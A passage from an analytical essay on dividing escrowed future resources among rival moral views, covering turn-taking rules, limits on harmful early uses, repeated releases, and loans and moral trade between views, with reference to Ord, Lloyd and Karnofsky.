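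An alternative is to give each slot to whoever has received the least so far by their own standards. Mackenzie and Komornik (2023), in *Fairly taking turns*, show how this can fail an impatient claimant. Suppose one claimant gives each slot 0.51 times the weight of the previous one, and another gives it 0.99 times. After the impatient claimant receives a slot, the patient one needs a long run of slots to catch up, and by then the remaining slots are worth almost nothing to the impatient claimant. The impatient claimant ends up with 49% of the total by its own standards if it received the first slot, but only 25% if it received the second.

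Exaggeration is a problem here too. Mackenzie and Komornik prove that even with two claimants, no rule can guarantee each of them half of the value and also ensure that neither gains by lying. A fixed rotation gives claimants no reason to lie, because it doesn't depend on what they say about their patience, but it is only approximately fair. If five views that discount at 2% a year take one-year turns, the first receives 20.8% of the value and the last 19.2%. With 50-year turns, the first receives 63% and the last about 1%. Short turns therefore help impatient views far more than a careful choice of order does.

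### Early uses that could harm other views

Some early uses could do lasting damage to what other views care about. It is better to test whether a use could destroy much more than the units it consumes than to ban all irreversible uses, which would rule out nearly everything, including meals and surgery. If using 1 unit brings a 1% chance of ruining the 95 units still in escrow, the expected damage is 0.95 units, nearly as much as the release itself consumes. Food and medicine carry almost no such risk.

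Self-replicating probes clearly fail this test, because they could seize the resources the escrow is meant to protect. Uses that destroy something irreplaceable also fail. Forethought mentions that some groups might want rocky planets to live on and others to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos. If people with a different view dismantled such places for raw materials, they could gain very little compared with what these groups would lose.

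People could also use resources released early to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand some of Bob's resources by threatening to mistreat animals. Forethought argues that preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, because on many views even a small amount of deliberate harm could outweigh much of the good in the future. A ban on using released units to create extreme suffering would therefore protect several views, including suffering-focused ones.

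Space law already contains a starting point for such rules. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for one another and addresses "potentially harmful interference" with other activities in space. But *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) describes the treaty as deeply aspirational. An escrow would need precise prohibitions and someone to enforce them.

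For modest risks, requiring compensation might be better than a ban. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm. Holders of a view could then go ahead with a risky project if they gave up enough of their own share to cover the expected damage.

A list of banned uses can be unfair. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban activities that it doesn't value but that a minority values highly. Holders of the early-lives view are especially vulnerable to such bans, because they want to create people, which is irreversible. Holders of other views would have a legitimate complaint if the new people changed the final division. Suppose shares are proportional to numbers of supporters, and each of the five views starts with 2 billion. If holders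 of the early-lives view created 2 billion more people who supported it, its share would rise from a fifth to a third. The managers could prevent this without banning births by basing the shares on the population at the start. The new people would still need enough resources to live well, and those resources could reasonably come from the early-lives view's share.

### Whether repeated releases would drain the escrow

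Each generation could ask for an early release of its own. In year 50 other people will be ill, and anyone who then discounts at 2% will want resources immediately as much as today's discounters do. If a longer escrow released 5 units every 50 years from a pool that didn't grow, the twentieth release would empty it in year 950.

Releasing a fixed percentage of whatever remains would never empty the pool, but it could nearly do so over a long reflection. The last column of the table shows how fast the pool would have to grow to stay the same size.

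| Released every 50 years | Left after 500 years without growth | Left after 10,000 years without growth | Yearly growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 13% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.004% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 35% | Practically nothing | 0.21% |

Very modest growth would be enough to replace what the escrow releases over a few centuries. But replacing 5% every 50 years for 10,000 years would require the pool to grow about 28,500-fold in total.

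Limited claims are unlikely to exhaust the escrow in practice, because relieving poverty costs little compared with the resources of space, and the first release might remove much of the need for later ones. The danger comes from unlimited claims, which may become more common as people get richer.

The managers could make releases less frequent over time, as in the schedule that AI Futures Project floated. Its first three releases, spread over a thousand years, would leave 70% of the original pool, whereas releasing 5% of what remains every 50 years would leave only 36% after 20 releases. But long gaps would not help anyone with an urgent need who was born and died between two releases. A small reserve for limited claims would serve those people better, and a fixed ceiling for each generation would stop the first from using it all up.

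## Loans, trades and compensation between views

Equal tranches give some early units to views that could easily have waited. The managers could correct this by deciding which claims are urgent, or the claimants could do so themselves by trading early units for later ones.

### Moral trade across time

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the exchange makes the world better. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign, that is ordinary trade even if their directors disagree about ethics, because the swap depends only on what each charity needs.

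A loan from a patient view to an impatient one is moral trade by this definition, since it is possible only because the two sides disagree about how much timing matters. Suppose the pool stays the same size for 50 years. People who discount at 2% a year will give up as much as 2.7 units in year 50 for 1 unit now, and a time-neutral lender gains from any repayment above 1 unit. If they agree on the midpoint, 1.85 units, the lender earns about 1.2% a year. The lender ends up with 0.85 of a unit more than it would have had without the loan, and the borrower gains the equivalent of about 0.3 of a unit today.

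Growth in the pool narrows this range, because the lender could have left the unit to grow. If the pool grows by 1% a year, the lender needs at least 1.64 units back. At 2% the range closes, and above that rate discounters do better by waiting than by borrowing.

Each of the five views puts a different price on an early unit:

| View | What 1 unit now is worth, in year-50 units |
| --- | --- |
| Time-neutral | 1 |
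| Early-lives (100-year deadline) | 2 |
| Discounting | 2.7 |
| Existing-people | Nearly all it has, until it holds 4 early units |
| Present-suffering | Nearly all it has, until it holds 1 early unit |

Suppose the escrow releases 1 unit to each view now and 19 in year 50. Holders of the existing-people view want 3 more early units, and could get them from holders of the first three views in the table by trading about 2.7 later units for each. They would give up 8 of their 19 later units, which they hardly need once everyone now alive has medicine and a comfortable income for life. In return, they would achieve all of their goal instead of 53%. Holders of the time-neutral view would end up with 21.7 units instead of 20, and nobody would do worse than with equal tranches alone. The managers would not have to judge whose claims were urgent, because that would be clear from how many later units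 people offered for early ones.

Repayment matters less when the lender and borrower want the same things, as the funders in Trammell's model do. If someone with a time-neutral total view lends to someone who discounts the future, and both spend everything on creating happy lives, the lender loses nothing even if the borrower never repays the loan. The loan only moves some of those lives to an earlier date.

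People whose views aren't represented in the deal could still object. Ord points out that moral trade makes things better only by the standards of the people who trade. A loan that paid for an early settlement in space could suit both lender and borrower but horrify people with suffering-focused views.

### Why loans need something to lend

If the escrow locks up everything, every view holds only a claim on resources in year 50. Trading these claims can't make any resources available today. A market for exchanging early resources for later ones therefore can't replace an early release, though it can make a small one much more useful.

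The alternative is to borrow from people who own things outside the escrow. Holders of views with limited claims could easily afford this. Fifty years of payments to end most extreme poverty would cost, in total, about 15% of one year's world output. Suppose the locked resources would support an economy a million times as large as today's, and holders of the present-suffering view are due a fifth of it. If they promised to repay lenders a hundredfold, a return of about 9.6% a year, they would owe less than 0.01% of a single year's output from their share. The difficulty would be persuading lenders that the escrow will open and that the debt will then be honoured.

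Discounters would find outside loans much harder to get. If ordinary investments return 3% a year, a lender who gives up a unit's worth of money today will want at least 4.4 units in year 50, but someone who discounts at 2% won't pay more than 2.7 units.

People can also trade changes in their behaviour. Even under a full lock, holders of the present-suffering view could offer some of their later units to people who stop eating meat today, much as Victoria trades with Paul. Ord warns that such offers can encourage bad behaviour, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start in the hope of receiving one. He doubts that this would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good.

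### Budgets for moral theories

Harry Lloyd, who defended discounting with the bunker case, has also worked out how moral theories might trade across time. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets an imaginary agent, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares as they like and make contracts with one another. The person should then do whatever the agents together end up doing.

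Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Under Lloyd's approach, she should split her donations 60 to 40. If she instead maximised expected moral value, the best-known rival approach, she would usually give everything to one cause.

Lloyd's example of a contract about the future has the structure of a loan. A person has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later, and is equally confident in two theories. The options are:

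- D, available only now, is worth 10 a unit on the first theory and 1 on the second.
- F, available only later, is worth 1 a unit on the first theory and 10 on the second.
- E, available at both dates, is worth 2 a unit on both.

Without a contract, the first theory's agent spends 50 units on D now and 50 on E later, and the second theory's agent spends 50 on E now and 50 on F later. Each theory scores 500 + 200 + 50, or 750. If the first agent controls the whole budget now and the second controls it later, they spend it all on D and then on F, and each theory scores 1,100. The gain arises, even without discounting, because one theory's best opportunity comes early and the other's comes late, as it would for a view about people now alive and a view about the distant future.

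The agents still have to agree on terms. Lloyd's rule ranks the acceptable deals from each side's point of view and picks the one that places the less satisfied side as high as possible. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) instead uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. It ranks gains of 4 and 4 above gains of 2 and 6, because the products are 16 and 12. For the loan between the time-neutral and discounting views, both rules give a repayment of 1.85 units.

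Neither rule compares how much good is at stake according to different views. Kaczmarek and his colleagues show that multiplying all the values one theory assigns by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged. Holders of the total view therefore couldn't demand better terms on the grounds that their share could support trillions of lives.

Contracts can also depend on events. In another of Lloyd's examples, the second budget has only a 20% chance of arriving, and one theory has much more to lose from how the other would spend it. That theory's agent gives up its choice over present spending, and in return the other agent promises to spend about 25 of its 50 later units in a way the first approves of.

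Lloyd then argues that if the money does arrive, the agents should follow the contract they would have made if they had known it was coming. That cuts the promise from 25 units to 5. He thinks it would be wrong for a theory to benefit from the person's earlier ignorance.

In an escrow, this rule could stop loans that both sides want. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the escrow collapses before year 50 and nobody repays anything. A time-neutral lender then needs a promise of at least 2 units, and a discounting borrower would promise up to 5.4. But if the escrow survived, Lloyd's rule would reset the debt to 1.85 units, the amount they would have agreed on if they had been certain of its survival. The lender's expected repayment would then be only 0.92 units, so the lender would refuse. Lloyd's imaginary agents don't foresee this, because he stipulates that they expect their contracts to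 be rigorously enforced.

Lloyd also holds that if the person in the first example fails to spend the early budget on D, she should still spend the later budget on F. That is reasonable for someone who has failed to act on her own best judgment, but between groups of people it would mean that a borrower owed repayment for a loan it never received.

### Separate pools of money

Open Philanthropy has tried something similar with real money. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, described a plan to give each of its worldviews a separate pool of money. One pool would go toward improving the long-term future, another toward helping people in the near term, and a third toward helping people and animals in the near term. Each pool would have its own standard for deciding whether to spend now or save. Open Philanthropy has since given away more than $4 billion and changed its name to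 Coefficient Giving, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The plan included a small test of how quickly a pool for impatient giving would be spent if the timing were flexible. Open Philanthropy expected to set aside about 10% of its money for straightforward charity. Half of that would be spent at a steady rate, and GiveWell, which evaluates charities, could recommend when to spend the rest. The options ranged from using it up in about 5 years to making it last for 50 or more. GiveWell settled near the fast end because it thought the advantages of giving early outweighed the investment returns from waiting.

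Karnofsky also suggested that pools could make deals. For example, the long-term pool might receive extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century was above some level, and the near-term pools might receive extra if it was below another. He proposed enforcing some deals that nobody had made, if the worldviews would have agreed to them before anyone knew the facts. He called these "fairness agreements". The managers of an escrow could use them to adjust final shares. However, whoever imagines the negotiation has a lot of control over its result, and Karnofsky was unsure how to identify such agreements in practice.

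In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere objects to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose an extra $1 million would do 10 units of good for the first cause this year but only 4 next year, and would do 2 units for the second cause this year and 5 next year. Moving $1 million from the second cause to the first this year, and back next year, would gain 6 units for the first and 3 for the second, but fixed annual budgets prevent this.

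Sempere accepts that trade between worldviews could capture these gains, but calls it a hack. The exchange rate would be "dangling" because it would depend on which side bargained harder. He would prefer funders to estimate how much they value each kind of good relative to the others and apply the same rate every year. He concedes that nobody can yet do this well, particularly for speculative work on the long-term future.

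One reader replied that fixed yearly budgets waste money even when a funder has only one worldview. The remedy is to let each pool move its own money between years, which requires no trade. The same reader warned that lending could defeat the purpose of having pools. If the managers of an AI risk pool grew more alarmed every year, they might keep borrowing more from the farmed animal pool, promising each time to repay when the alarm passed. But the farmed animal pool exists partly to protect against the possibility that the alarm is mistaken.

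Sempere is right about the waste, but his remedy needs a single funder whose values can set the exchange rate. Rival claimants to an escrow have no such funder, so they would have to bargain over the rate or have someone else set it. The reader's remedy isn't available either, because a lock stops holders from moving their own share to an earlier date. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* avoids putting all moral values on one scale, but still divides resources according to how credible each worldview seems. It accepts that it will therefore not do as much good as possible by any single standard.

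### When a lender or borrower loses support

An escrow is meant to let people change their minds, so some views will have much less support when their loans fall due. Lloyd considers a case in which a theory lends resources and the person then loses most of her credence in it. He thinks the theory's claim should shrink, because the "dead hand" of past credences shouldn't govern what she does now. In his view, she should work out at each decision what the agents would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences.

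Suppose the time-neutral view lends its 1 early unit for 1.85, and its credence then falls from 20% to 10%. Under Lloyd's rule, it would have had only half a unit to lend, so it can now claim only 0.92. The other half unit counts as having belonged all along to whichever view gained the credence, and the borrower owes something for it if that view would have lent it.

This is plausible for one person, since she wrongs nobody by dropping a bargain between two sides of her own conscience. It is much less plausible for groups, because the lender gave up resources that it could have used. A borrower could even reduce what it owed by spending the loan on persuading the lender's supporters to change their minds. A reader of Lloyd's paper also worried that budgets that always follow current credences take resources from views that saved and give them to views that spent.

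The reader suggested changing each view's share of all resources by the same number of percentage points as its credence. A view whose share had grown from 20% to 30% through saving would still have 25% after losing 5 points of credence. But the same loss would leave a view with −2% if spending had already reduced its share to 3%.

Lenders face a bigger risk from borrowers who lose support. If the discounting view borrows 1 unit and its credence then falls from 20% to 1%, its share of the 95 later units is 0.95, so it can repay only about half of what it owes. Lloyd's objection to the dead hand doesn't justify cancelling this debt, because repayment would go to a view that people still find credible.

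If lenders bear that loss, they will charge more or refuse to lend. If all the views share it, people who suspect that their view won't survive scrutiny will have a strong reason to borrow heavily. The managers could instead guarantee every recognised view a minimum final share and let its holders borrow only against that. A guaranteed 2 units would support a loan of about 1.1 units at the middle price, which is enough for the present-suffering view but not for the existing-people view. The guarantee would also commit up to 10 of the 95 later units before any reflection took place.

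Loans can also fail because lenders are too confident that reflection will prove them right. The agents in Lloyd's model are each certain that their own theory is true, so each expects an infallible oracle to agree with it. People that certain would expect to receive the whole pool in year 50, so a promise of repayment from it would be worth nothing to them. If time-neutral lenders instead think that their view might win everything, and that the shares will otherwise stay the same, they need more than 2.7 units for each unit they lend once they put their chance of winning above about 63%. Discounters won't agree to repay that much.

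### Losses that no payment can repair

Compensating the existing-people view in year 50 can't help the people who die during the escrow, whether or not compensation is owed. A promise of later payment, however large, helps them only if they can borrow against it while they are alive.

Compensation also fails if the view receiving it doesn't value what is offered. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on a dream car or on saving a child's life. George mostly believes in common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but he gives some credence to a demanding theory on which he must save the child. The demanding theory's representative wants a deal but has nothing to offer, because the common-sense representative is already content.

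If the managers of an escrow tried to compensate holders of the present-suffering view with more units in year 50, the payment would come too late to prevent the pain. People who believe in strict duties may refuse compensation altogether. Ord notes that they can't accept any trade that requires them to do what they think is forbidden. Some may think it is forbidden to leave a person in agony for 50 years, whatever they are offered in return.

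Compensation in kind sometimes works where extra resources don't. For example, people with suffering-focused views could be offered a permanent ban on creating extreme suffering, and people with most other views would lose very little by accepting it.

Impatient views are hard to compensate after they have been harmed, but the same features make them good trading partners beforehand. They place little value on their share of later resources, which patient views value highly. An impatient view can exchange that share for something useful only while the people or animals it cares about are still alive.

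### Who signs and who enforces

A contract between views needs someone to sign on behalf of each view. Lloyd's agents are imaginary, and Open Philanthropy's pools all belonged to one funder, so neither had to decide who would sign. In an escrow, the holders of each view could elect a representative, but those the view is meant to help might have little or no say, since most people who want to relieve extreme poverty are not extremely poor and farmed animals can't vote. Most of the people who hold the view in year 50 will not have taken out the loan, but they will have to repay it, perhaps while new sufferers need the same resources.

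Factual trust, one of two kinds of trust that Ord says moral trade requires, is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria and Paul ask each other once a year whether they have kept their promises, and either can end the deal at any time. This works for a diet but not for a loan, because a borrower who has already spent the money would gain by ending the deal.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Suppose some time-neutral people were already going to spend their early unit on relieving severe poverty. If they lend it to the present-suffering view instead, that view gives up 1.85 later units for relief that would have happened without the loan. Lenders have a reason to hide such plans. Ord thinks this kind of trust is hardest to establish over long periods, because people can't predict what they themselves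 would otherwise have done.

He also observes that if nobody enforces a deal and breaking it would harm nobody's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to keep it. Suppose holders of the present-suffering view in year 50 judge actions only by their results. If they must choose between helping people in pain and repaying a wealthy time-neutral foundation, they will think they ought to default on the loan.

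Ord's simplest remedy is for each side to place money in escrow and forfeit it if it breaks the deal. Loans between views are unusually easy to enforce because the managers already hold the borrower's later units. They can subtract the repayment before releasing the rest, so the borrower's successors never have to decide whether to repay. The managers could also publish every loan from the start so that nobody could later dispute what was owed.

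This protects lenders against reluctant borrowers but not against the managers. In year 50 the borrower may have many supporters and the lender few, and the managers could come under pressure to write off the debt. Lenders who doubt that the managers would resist can ask to be repaid in stages, from any tranches the escrow releases before then. They can also lend less, which is often enough for borrowers who need only a unit or two to prevent deaths and relieve pain.
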